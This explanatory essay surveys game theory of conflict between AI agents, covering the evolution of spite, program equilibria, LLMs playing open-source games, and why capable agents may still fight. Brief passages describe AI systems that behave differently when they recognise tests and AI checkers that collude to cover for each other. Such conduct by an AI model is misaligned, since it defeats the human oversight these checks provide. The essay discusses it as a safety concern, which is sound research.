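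A clever animal has to feed its own brain, but a developer can train one skilled deceiver and run many copies. This spreads the cost of training and lowers k for each copy, which reduces the effective cost of deception. Heller and Mohlin assume that victims never learn, on the ground that every deceiver tells a different story. But copies of one model would probably tell similar stories, and agents that shared records of past encounters could learn to see through them, which would lower q and raise the effective cost.

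Their assumption that agents see each other's preferences perfectly when deception fails matters even more. If each agent sees the other's preferences with a probability below 1, cooperation in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma is unstable, however much deception reduces an agent's payoff. Mutual defection is unstable too, so these games again have no stable outcome. An outcome that is both efficient and a Nash equilibrium remains stable however likely agents are to see each other's preferences.

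### Fixed actions and complex strategies

All these models assume that agents respond to each other's preferences by playing an equilibrium. An agent could instead ignore its opponent's preferences and always do the same thing. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton added such agents and penalized each strategy for its complexity.

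Their example is a game in which each player chooses an amount a, such as how much a firm produces, and receives

own a × (κ × other's a + m − own a).

The number κ measures how one player's choice affects the other. If it is negative, each player's output harms its rival, as when two firms sell in the same market. An agent's utility is its own payoff plus α times its rival's payoff, so a positive α is altruism and a negative α is spite. Possajennikov had shown in 2000 that if agents know each other's α and respond rationally, the only evolutionarily stable value is

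α = κ/(2 − κ).

With κ = 0.5, this gives an altruistic α of 1/3. With κ = −0.5, it gives a spiteful α of −0.2. In the second case, with m = 1, two selfish agents each produce 0.4 and earn 0.160. If one becomes spiteful, it produces more, and its rival anticipates this and produces less. The spiteful agent then earns 0.161 and the rival 0.156. The rival does very slightly better if it becomes spiteful too, though its earnings still round to 0.156. Both agents are then spiteful and earn less than when both were selfish.

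The spiteful agent gains only because its rival backs down, so it gains nothing against an agent whose output is fixed. DiGiovanni and colleagues showed that once such fixed-output agents are possible, the spiteful or altruistic population is only neutrally stable, and so is a population that always plays the selfish equilibrium. If working out a best reply slightly reduces an agent's payoff, fixed-output agents avoid that loss, and the only evolutionarily stable strategy is to play the selfish equilibrium without working out a reply. The proof requires a game with a single equilibrium, so it does not cover the hawk-dove game.

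Agents that play many different games also need effort to learn and store a separate habit for each one. A single preference that works tolerably in all of them may take less effort. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated ten agents that played two versions of the output game, with a penalty for every separate number a strategy used. When the penalty was high enough, the population settled on rational agents with a shared α, whose sign depended on the games.

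Even rare games could strongly affect which preferences evolved. When one game had strongly harmful effects (κ = −0.75) and the other had weakly helpful ones (κ = 0.05), spite evolved even if the harmful game made up a small share of play, and it hardly grew once that share passed about 10%. Likewise, altruism evolved when the strong effects were helpful and the weak ones harmful, even if the helpful game was rare. When the two effects were equally strong and equally common, the agents became somewhat altruistic.

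The researchers set the penalty for each number at about the lowest level that reliably produced such agents, which was at least a hundred times the penalty for rational calculation. They acknowledge that this may look unrealistically large but argue that learning a new habit for every situation could plausibly be more demanding than reasoning. The simulations therefore show how shared preferences could evolve but provide little evidence of how often they would.

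Penalties for complexity also weaken the case that stable outcomes must be efficient. A handshaker has to recognise its own kind and switch between two ways of playing. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that this makes it more complex than an agent with one fixed action, so a few handshakers in a population at the selfish equilibrium would incur a penalty and gain nothing from the residents. An inefficient population can then be stable, contrary to Heller and Mohlin. The disagreement is over whether recognition carries a penalty. If there is a small penalty, the threshold of s/2 applies, and a cluster of handshakers can still invade where a lone one cannot. AI agents may be able to recognise each other with little penalty by comparing code.

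DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could favour shared preferences in a similar way. Rewards act like material payoffs, developers often penalise complex policies, and neural networks may be biased towards simple functions. An agent trained on many tasks might then learn one general attitude to others and apply it everywhere. The argument applies only to the extent that training meets the model's assumptions, including that agents know what their opponents want.

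### Selection for spite

Spite can also evolve without changing how rivals behave, if selection depends on relative success. Clifton points out in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that when developers keep the agents that do best compared with their opponents, an agent has reason to sacrifice some of its own score to reduce theirs.

The hawk-dove game shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose two agents meet and selection depends on the difference between their payoffs. A Hawk gets 6 more than a Dove. Two Hawks average −2 each, so the expected difference between them is zero, as it is between two Doves. Fighting is therefore better whatever the other agent does. The loss from injury doesn't affect this choice because, on average, it falls equally on both agents when they fight. Even if an injury reduced a payoff by 60 instead of 10, both agents would fight, and each would average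 −27.

In a larger tournament, harming one opponent does less for an agent's rank. If N agents all play each other, and selection depends on each agent's score minus the average score of the others, the equilibrium share of Hawks is

0.6 × N/(N − 2)

when N is greater than 5. With five agents or fewer, everyone fights. With ten, 75% are Hawks and the average payoff falls from 1.2 to about 0.19. With a hundred, the share is 61%, hardly different from the ordinary result. Training that pits two agents against each other and keeps the winner therefore creates much more pressure towards aggression than ranking agents in a large and varied pool.

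An agent that learns to fight in such a tournament is not necessarily spiteful. It may harm rivals only to raise its rank, and stop when rank no longer matters. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton count an agent as spiteful only if it wants to thwart others as an end in itself, even if it wants this just in certain situations. Such a preference could persist after training.

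Spite is one of several preferences that Clifton calls conflict-prone. Others include a taste for risk and unforgivingness, which is an agent's willingness to punish a rival indefinitely rather than accept any settlement but the one the agent prefers. All of them shrink the range of settlements an agent prefers to conflict. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* explains that a spiteful agent minds a destructive conflict less, because its rival also suffers, and enjoys victory more, because its rival goes without. In the running example, an agent that values a rival's loss more than a quarter as much as an equal gain of its own would rather fight than yield to a rival that is certain to play Hawk.

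The evidence that AI training produces such preferences is indirect. Clifton argues by analogy with evolutionary models of spite and of hostility to outsiders, and does not present a trained system that became spiteful. The simulations by DiGiovanni and colleagues used simple formal agents rather than neural networks. Clifton also suggests that an AI system that learns from people's choices may copy a bias towards conflict that those people would not endorse on reflection.

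The Center on Long-Term Risk, where the three researchers work, recommends some precautions that may take little effort. Developers could avoid selecting agents by relative performance in tasks with several agents, and could filter out human feedback that might reward spite. The first precaution would still let spite arise through harmful competition, because spite raises an agent's own payoff in the output game.

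Removing spite could also make an AI agent easier to exploit. If rivals believe an agent will never accept a loss to hurt them, they may offer it worse deals. Macé and colleagues doubt that this risk outweighs the benefit, partly because the change would do harm only if it altered rivals' beliefs about the agent. They think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to hurt.

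## Agents that read each other's programs

An agent that knows what its rival wants must still work out what the rival will do. Software agents could skip this step by reading the code that makes the rival's decision. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) builds a theory on the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read and compare.

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs an action, such as Hawk or Dove. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs from which neither player gains by submitting a different one. Both players submit at the same time, so neither can gain an advantage by committing first. The rules also have to cover programs that never finish running. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*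 (Oesterheld, 2022) either excludes such programs or assigns them a default action, such as defection.

### Comparing code

The simplest cooperative program is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two CliqueBots get 3 each. If one player submits a different program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1, so it is an equilibrium for both players to submit CliqueBot.

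In the hawk-dove version, the program shares with an exact copy of itself and fights every other program. With V = 6 and C = 10, two copies get 3 each. A player who submits a different program always faces an opponent that fights, and so gets 0 by yielding or −2 by fighting. Sharing is therefore an equilibrium, although in the ordinary game a player gains by attacking anyone who shares.

Impostors could give Robson's secret handshake and then defect. CliqueBot also prevents this, because its signal is its entire decision procedure, and no program can show that procedure and then behave differently. A few copies of CliqueBot can invade the mixture of 60% Hawks and 40% Doves because they earn 1.2 against the residents, as Hawks do, but 3 against each other. Once nearly everyone uses CliqueBot, any alternative earns at most 0, so CliqueBot is an ESS without needing the tie-breaking rule.

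These programs cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. Critch (2016) notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that if one player writes such a program in C++ and the other in Python, the two will defect against each other. In the hawk-dove game, they would fight and get −2 each. If two incompatible versions each made up half of a population, everyone would average 0.5, less than the 1.2 that ordinary Hawks and Doves earn. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that agents with different jobs may need different code. For example, two charities could both use AI to allocate donations, but each system might contain code specific to that charity's causes.

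### Transparency multiplies the equilibria

The same threat can enforce many other agreements. Suppose that when the programs match, player A attacks a third of the time and player B never attacks. A then averages 4 and B averages 2. B cannot improve on this, because any other program would trigger an attack by A and earn B at most 0. If the agreement has A always attack, A gets 6 and B gets 0, and B still has no better program to submit. The threat can even enforce a wasteful agreement. If both players attack 70% of the time, each averages 0.55, and neither can do better by changing only its own program.

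In the running example, an equilibrium can produce any pair of average payoffs if neither is below 0 and their sum is at most 6. The lower limit is 0 because a player can always get that much by yielding. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) states Tennenholtz's version, which is that a program equilibrium can produce any payoffs the players could reach by randomising independently, as long as each player gets at least what the others cannot prevent it from getting.

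*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) extended the result to conditional commitments in general, including contracts and the choice of a lawyer. Such commitments can be circular. If two retailers both advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment respond to the other side's commitment rather than to the resulting action. In their divorce example, a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer is then never worse for a spouse than any other choice, even though the payoffs are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

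In the model by Kalai and colleagues, commitments are voluntary, since each player can also play the original game without making one. Commitments also let the two players hold a lottery that neither controls. For example, each player could put a random 0 or 1 in its commitment, with the first player winning the prize if the numbers match and the second winning it if they differ. Either player can make the result fair by picking its own number at random, whatever the other does. Kalai and colleagues showed that, with such lotteries, a single set of commitments can support every payoff combination that gives each player at least its guaranteed minimum.

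Transparency therefore removes the hawk-dove model's single prediction for one population, which was 60% Hawks. The payoffs are then consistent with equal sharing, one-sided surrender and frequent fighting. Players may also aim for different equilibria and end up fighting, for example if each submits a program that demands 4 of the 6 and fights anyone who refuses.

### Proving what the other program will do

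A less fragile program would examine what the other program does, however it is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) introduced programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them. A later version, DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches only for proofs up to a fixed length. No opponent can exploit it, because it cooperates only if it finds a valid proof that the opponent will cooperate.

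Two DupocBots may seem to be stuck, since each needs a proof about the other, whose action depends on finding a proof about the first. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, resolves this. It states that if a proof system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", then it can also prove the statement itself. The relevant statement here is "both DupocBots cooperate", and the argument has four steps:

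1. Suppose this statement had a proof short enough for the programs to find.
2. Each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true.
3. The first two steps follow from the code alone, so the proof system can prove that the statement is true if it has a proof.
4. By Löb's theorem, the statement does have a proof. Both programs find it and cooperate.

Real programs can't search for proofs forever, so the argument needs a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. Critch proved one that applies when the length limit is high enough, and it allows many differently written programs to cooperate.

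CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, sounds friendlier than DupocBot, but two CupodBots defect against each other. This happens because "both defect" is now the statement that becomes true if it has a proof. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled the open question of what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout one program produces the other, so the two must take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects, so it defects while CupodBot cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues checked this result and their other proofs by computer.

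In the hawk-dove game, the equivalent of DupocBot fights unless it can prove that its rival will play Dove. Two such programs share, and a player who switches to a program that attacks gets −2. But against Hawks and Doves this program earns the same as Retaliator, so Doves can spread by drift, which then lets Hawks invade. CliqueBot avoids this problem by fighting Doves as well.

The proof search can also fail because it runs out of time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that then defects has still chosen the better action, whatever its opponent does. But in the hawk-dove game, a program that fights by default gets −2 if its opponent also fights, whereas yielding would have given it 0.

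### Running the other program

An agent can also find out what another program will do by running it. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on without end. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that has a small chance of ending the chain at each level. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a version that cooperates immediately with 1% probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the action it observes.

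When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations is 99 levels deep on average, but it always ends. The innermost program cooperates, and each program above it copies the move of the one it simulates, so both players cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, with levels of simulation in place of rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that always defects against it gets 5 with a 1% chance and 1 otherwise. That averages 1.04, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation.

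In the hawk-dove game, a program that always attacks averages −1.92 against this kind of simulator. A rival can still gain by attacking about 0.3% of the time, because the simulator copies only 99% of its attacks. The gain is less than 0.0001 per contest, so sharing is very nearly an equilibrium.

Simulation gives the same treatment to programs that act alike, and it works even on code too complicated for proofs. With three players, each program has two others to simulate, so the number of simulations can grow without limit. Cooper and colleagues let the programs use a shared sequence of random numbers to decide how deep the simulations go. This makes the simulations stop and restores a folk theorem for any number of players. They also proved that simulation without shared random numbers cannot achieve everything that comparing code can.

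### Which programs survive selection

Since so many outcomes are possible, Duclaux and colleagues studied which ones selection would produce. They used a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Their library contained eight programs. Two each play a fixed action, and two are DupocBot and CupodBot. The other four run the opponent against fixed test programs. One of the four, TitForTatBot, does whatever its opponent would do against an unconditional cooperator.

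The equilibria fall into three groups. In the first, both players always cooperate and get 2 each, which requires each of them to use DupocBot with a probability of at least one-ninth. The second contains a single equilibrium, in which both players mix three programs, cooperate together 61% of the time and average 1.5 each. In the third, both players always defect and get 0.

The researchers then drew 1,000 random starting populations and applied the replicator equation. All 1,000 ended in full cooperation, and 955 of them kept a mixture of DupocBot, TitForTatBot and unconditional cooperators. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, but DupocBot can invade it because it earns 0 against defectors, as they do against each other, and 2 against other DupocBots. Unconditional cooperators can't exceed two-thirds of the final population, because a defector earns 3 against each of them and would then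 average more than the 2 earned from mutual cooperation.

The result depends somewhat on which programs are available. Duclaux and colleagues added two "troll" programs, each of which cooperates with every program except one. With a troll that does not cooperate with DupocBot, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. The outcomes of two pairings in the original library also depend on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs must be. The main results assume one answer to this problem. Under the other answer, 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation.

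The choice of game probably matters more. If the library contains only Hawk, Dove and a "prover" that fights unless it can prove its rival will yield, the payoffs are those of the Retaliator game, in which a few provers cannot invade the mixture of Hawks and Doves. DupocBot gives up nothing by defecting against defectors in the Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas a prover loses 2 each time it fights a Hawk. The finding that selection favours cooperation therefore does not necessarily hold in contests where punishment hurts the punisher.

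### How much an agent needs to see

Companies seldom publish their agents' full code, so Duclaux and colleagues also gave each program only a set of probabilities for which of the eight programs it faced, with higher probabilities for those that resembled the true one. The program computed its reply to each of the eight, then cooperated if those it would cooperate with had a high enough total probability. The researchers measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that this information removed, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

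The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium. The information made it hard to tell apart programs that behave alike (middle column) or programs with similar code (right-hand column).

| Probability required before cooperating | Information about behaviour | Information about code |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| **60%** | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| **70%** | 0.44 | 0.37 |
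| **80%** | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| **90%** | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| **100%** | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With a required probability of 80% and information about behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, while every simulated population reached full cooperation at 0.48. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled and cooperated about 20% of the time. Under the other answer to the problem about proof lengths, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

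Duclaux and colleagues proved a more general result that explains why some information is useless. A player has undetectable deviations if it can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the other side but takes a different action. If both players have undetectable deviations, the equilibria in which neither randomises have exactly the same outcomes as those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only mutual defection remains. In the hawk-dove game, the players no longer share, and one takes the 6 while the other yields.

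Testing an agent on sample cases may not close this gap, since the agent could act differently in any untested case. Duclaux and colleagues note that tests deter bad behaviour only if the agent can't tell them apart from the real contest. They connect this to AI systems that can recognise when someone is evaluating them.

Cooperation between AI agents can also be bad for people. Some safety methods use one AI system to check another, and systems that cooperate might cover for each other instead. The main practical lesson Duclaux and colleagues draw is that developers who rely on such checks may want to limit how much the systems can learn about each other.

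### Cooperating with similar agents

Agents may not need to know each other's programs if they know how similar the programs are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives each agent only one number, a noisy measure of the difference between their policies. Its example is a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Each player chooses a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the number it sees is no higher than that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent.

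If both players choose a threshold of 1, their agents always cooperate and get 3 each. Suppose one player lowers its threshold to 0.9 in order to defect more often. The gap of 0.1 makes the two agents less similar, which raises the numbers that both agents see. This player's agent then defects 20% of the time and the other agent defects 10% of the time. The player gains 0.2 from its own agent's defections but loses 0.3 from the other agent's, so its average payoff falls to 2.9.

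The same measure does not sustain sharing in the hawk-dove game. A player that lowers its threshold to 0.85 attacks 30% of the time, faces attacks 15% of the time, and averages a payoff of 3.225 instead of 3. A measure that reacted more strongly to the difference between the policies would shrink this gain but not eliminate it, because the deviator would still attack more often than its rival. Sustaining sharing requires a measure that jumps as soon as the policies differ at all. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that a suitable measure exists for any outcome that gives both players at least their guaranteed minimum, and that two values are enough for such a measure.

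Similarity can also reduce the number of equilibria. They proved that, for some symmetric games and under certain conditions on the similarity measure, there is only one efficient equilibrium, and it treats both players equally. The proof requires that each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff, whatever the other player does. This is true of their Prisoner's Dilemma but not of the hawk-dove game, where the effect of attacking depends on whether the other side attacks too.

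In one set of experiments with learning agents, policies that started out random usually ended up defecting. Policies first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and to defect against random opponents reached partial cooperation.

### Language models as readers and writers of programs

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well language models can predict a strategy's behaviour from its code. The models had to predict whether each of 239 human-written strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the comments and strategy names were removed, and 84% of the time when every other name in the code was also replaced with meaningless text. Reasoning step by step raised the accuracy of Mistral Small,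 a much weaker model, from 40% to 80% on the original code.

Newer models would presumably do better, but the test covers only part of what an agent needs to know. A strategy that cooperates with a constant cooperator may be an unconditional cooperator or a Retaliator, and a potential attacker would need to know which. The models also did worse on strategies that use randomness, as mixed strategies in a contest would.

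In a second experiment, copies of Kimi K2, an open Chinese model, wrote programs to play for them. Each program received the opponent's code and played ten rounds of a game. The agents could then study what had happened and rewrite their programs, for up to ten versions in total. Prompts created three types of agent. They told payoff maximisers only to maximise their payoff, told cooperative agents to also avoid deception and exploitation, and allowed deceptive agents to mislead others through their code.

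Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner put the average payoffs into the replicator equation. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mixture. In the Coin Game, two players collect coins on a grid, and a player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of their colour. Payoff maximisers took over this game from every starting mixture.

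They call these outcomes approximate program equilibria. The evidence for that is limited, because in a true program equilibrium no agent can gain by switching to any other program, and the replicator analysis covered only three types of agent. The agents' programs also made less use of the opponent's code after the first version. Only about 10% of the later versions showed no link to the opponent's previous program, so the agents still reacted to each other, but mostly by rewriting their code between games. This resembles ordinary repeated play more than the one-round cooperation that program equilibrium makes possible.

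### Neural networks as programs

The programs in these theories are a few lines long, whereas a large language model consists of billions of numbers. Exact comparison can still recognize identical copies of such a model, but nothing else. Cooper and colleagues warn that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that for two networks to read each other, at least one must take in a network as large as itself, while most successful networks are far larger than their inputs.

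Simulation avoids the need for proofs, but to run its rival an agent would need the rival's weights, instructions and other inputs, which companies with closed models do not release. It is easier to learn that a rival uses the same base model, but this is weak evidence of how the rival will act in a particular contest, since one model can behave very differently under different instructions.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters that read a rival's code and estimate what it will do. This makes program games more practical, but it replaces DupocBot's proof with a judgement that may be wrong. An opponent could write code that looks cooperative to the model reading it but defects when it runs.

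Training might also produce agents that respond to each other's internal parameters. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, studied a simple model in which each agent has a single adjustable number, θ, and cooperates with probability

σ(own θ + γ × other's θ),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The coupling γ measures how strongly an agent's behaviour depends on the other's parameter. Suppose both agents start near a 50% chance of cooperating and adjust θ to raise their own payoffs. They then move towards cooperation if γ exceeds

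(T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S),

where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator, and S for cooperating with a defector. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 3/7, or about 0.43.

In the hawk-dove example, with Dove as the cooperative action, the threshold is only 1/11 because fights are so damaging. But the formula describes only the first steps of learning. If the coupling is only slightly above 1/11, two agents can still end up with one always fighting and the other always yielding. Todorov and colleagues also let small networks learn the coupling. Networks that began above the threshold reached cooperation, but those that began with no coupling did not reliably do so. Agents with access to each other's parameters therefore do not necessarily learn to use them.

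It may be more practical for each agent to submit a short, readable program for a particular contest. One example is a smart contract, which carries out an agreement automatically. Others could check the program by proof or simulation without understanding the network that wrote it. They would also need assurance that the program controls what the agent does. If the agent can act outside the program, or its operator can replace the program after inspection, the agent can deviate undetected and others cannot rely on what they inspected.

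## Why agents that understand each other may still fight

Fighting destroys value, so two agents that can foresee the result of a fight should prefer to settle in advance. If they could always settle, conflict between AI agents would disappear as the agents became more capable. The political scientist James Fearon examined the same idea for states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), where he asked why rational leaders ever go to war.

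Suppose A and B dispute a divisible prize worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. War is therefore worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each side, and any split that gives A between 40 and 60 is at least as good for both as fighting. More generally, if A wins with probability p, A will accept anything above 100p − 10, and B will concede anything below 100p + 10. Whatever the odds, the range of possible settlements is 20 wide, which is the total the two sides would lose by fighting.

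This range disappears if both sides are too optimistic. If private information leads each side to put its chance of winning at 65%, each expects 65 − 10 = 55 from war. Together they demand 110, so no split of 100 satisfies both.

In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) built on Fearon's work to classify the causes of conflict between agents that maximise expected utility. They call a conflict costly if every agent would have preferred some other outcome. Such a conflict can arise because agents keep information private, cannot bind themselves to a settlement, or make incompatible demands. Fearon did not list incompatible demands, because he assumed that agents reach an efficient equilibrium whenever one exists. Agents may also fight because the conflict is not costly in this sense, as when one agent prefers fighting to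 any settlement the other would accept.

### Private information

Private information can lead to war even if nobody is overconfident. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and each side loses 10 by fighting. B is either strong, with an 80% chance of winning, or weak, with a 20% chance, so war is worth 70 to a strong B and 10 to a weak B. A does not know which type it faces and can make one final offer. If A offers 70, B always accepts and A keeps 30. If A offers 10, a weak B accepts and A keeps 90, but a strong B fights and A gets 10. When the two types are equally likely, the low offer earns A an average of 50, so A makes that offer and half of these disputes end in war.

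If A could inspect B fully, it would offer each type of B just enough to avoid war. But B may be able to choose what A sees. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 why agents might reveal everything voluntarily. Suppose equal numbers of agents have an 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% chance of winning, and rivals concede to each agent a share equal to the chance they think it has. If everyone stays silent, everyone gets 50%. The strongest agents can get 80% by proving their strength. The remaining silent agents then get their average of 40%, so those with a 60% chance also come forward. This "unravelling" continues until only the weakest agents stay silent, and rivals can infer from their silence that they are weak.

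Unravelling stops early if some agents have no way to prove their strength. If half of them lack the means, silence is no longer clear evidence of weakness. The silent agents then have an average chance of about 43%, so an agent that could prove it has a 40% chance does better by staying silent.

Disclosure may also be dangerous. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country whose army has a weak point in one of two places. Its rival would gain from a surprise attack on the right place but lose more from attacking the wrong one, so it does not launch a surprise attack while it has to guess. Inspectors sent to measure the army's strength would also find the weak point. A strong country may therefore refuse inspection, even though its refusal leads to war.

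Conditional disclosure can solve this problem. An agent reveals its strength only to a rival that has bound itself to reveal its own, accept the agreed settlement and not exploit what it learns. It reveals nothing to any other rival and punishes it. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that with such commitments, every efficient outcome is an equilibrium if it gives each agent at least as much as it could expect under the worst punishment. This extends the folk theorem for commitments to agents with private information.

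To put this into practice, they suggest that agents place copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies read each other's full code but report only what the agents have agreed to disclose, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything else. The usual obstacles to reading programs remain. Neural networks are hard to interpret, and each agent must show that the code in the box controls its behaviour.

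Clifton gives three reasons why disclosure may fail even between very capable agents. Designing a more transparent successor takes time, and an agent that stops to do it may fall behind its rivals. Agents may also become able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect an opponent or build such a successor. Finally, a very complex system's willingness to fight may depend on so many factors that rivals could discover it only by running resource-intensive simulations. The first two problems might go away as AI develops, but the third could be permanent.

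### Promises that agents cannot bind themselves to keep

Agents that know everything about each other may still fight if one is growing stronger. Suppose that A and B will divide a prize worth 100 next year, and that a war would cost each of them 10. A's chance of winning a war will fall from 50% now to 20% by then. If A attacks now, it expects 50 − 10 = 40. If it waits, B will concede at most 30, because B could expect 80 − 10 = 70 from a war. A therefore attacks, although both would prefer a binding promise that gave A 45 next year. Better prediction does not help, because A already correctly predicts that B will break an unenforceable promise.

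A similar problem arises when the prize is indivisible. Two countries could draw lots for a holy site, but the loser may then prefer to fight unless something binds it to the result.

Software agents may be able to solve such problems by showing each other code that makes them keep their promises. Clifton also mentions a "value handshake", in which two AGIs build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. B's promise must then bind the stronger system B will become, not just the program A inspects today.

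Making commitments somewhat more credible can increase conflict. Consider an agent that demands something from a target and threatens to do 10 units of harm if the target refuses. Giving in costs 40% of targets 3 and the rest 8, and the threatener cannot tell them apart. It gains 6 if the target gives in, and loses 4 if it carries out the threat. The result depends on how likely the threatener is to follow through after a refusal:

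| Chance of following through | Targets that give in | Average gain from threatening | Threats carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | None | −0.8 | None, because threatening does not pay |
| **50%** | 40% | 1.2 | 30% |
| **90%** | All | 6 | None, because everyone gives in |

At 20%, refusing brings an expected loss of only 2, so every target refuses and the agent makes no threats. At 50%, the expected loss is 5, so threats become profitable, but some targets still refuse. Clifton reports that internal modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk also found that greater credibility can increase the losses from conflict. Even perfect credibility prevents fights only if the target has not made an opposing commitment.

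### Incompatible demands

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) illustrates miscoordination with two AI assistants arranging a meeting. The first prefers slot 1 and the second prefers slot 2. An assistant gets 3 for meeting in its preferred slot, 1 for meeting in another slot, and 0 for not meeting. Each assistant submits a program that can read the other program's code.

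A stubborn program always chooses its owner's favourite slot. A flexible one does the same unless it reads that the other program is stubborn, and then it accepts the other's slot. An assistant that thinks there is more than a one-third chance that its counterpart is flexible expects to earn more from a stubborn program than from always accepting the other's slot, which guarantees a payoff of 1. If both assistants believe this, both submit stubborn programs and no meeting takes place. Each program reads the other's code perfectly, but neither assistant could read that code before choosing its own program. Commitment races lead to the same result when each agent binds itself before it can verify what the other has done.

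Agents may refuse to settle a conflict by coin toss if each expects the other to yield. In the running hawk-dove game, a toss for the prize of 6 is worth 3 to each side. But an agent that thinks its rival is 70% likely to yield expects 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 2 = 3.6 from standing firm, so it refuses the toss. If its rival thinks the same, they fight and get −2 each. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add that asking the players what they expect may not help, because each gains by claiming that it expected to win.

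### Agents that prefer conflict

If an agent wants to harm its rival, a better understanding between them may only confirm that no settlement is possible. Suppose A and B each value the other's loss half as much as an equal gain of their own. War over the prize of 100 still leaves each with an average of 40, but because war also hurts the other side, neither will accept a settlement of less than about 46.7. The range of possible settlements shrinks from 40–60 to about 46.7–53.3. If they value the other's loss as much as an equal gain of their own, only an even split remains, and if they value it more, they fight.

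Clifton considers preferences this extreme unlikely, but weaker spite still narrows the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, so smaller misjudgements of strength can cause one. If an agent is unforgiving and its rival wants a different settlement, no such range exists. Selection need not eliminate unforgiving agents. Clifton cites a 2003 model by Abreu and Sethi in which they remain a stable part of the population because more rational behaviour puts agents at some disadvantage.

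### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents that cannot agree on a settlement may still be able to agree on a less destructive way to resolve their dispute. Suppose A and B are about to go to war over a territory. They could instead hold a lottery in which each has the same chance of winning as in the war. With even odds and the costs above, each expects 50 instead of 40. They only need to agree to replace the war with something that has the same odds, not on what a fair division would be. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), DiGiovanni suggests using a simulated war for this purpose and mentions single combat as a historical precedent.

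This is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever strategies they started with. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the concept.

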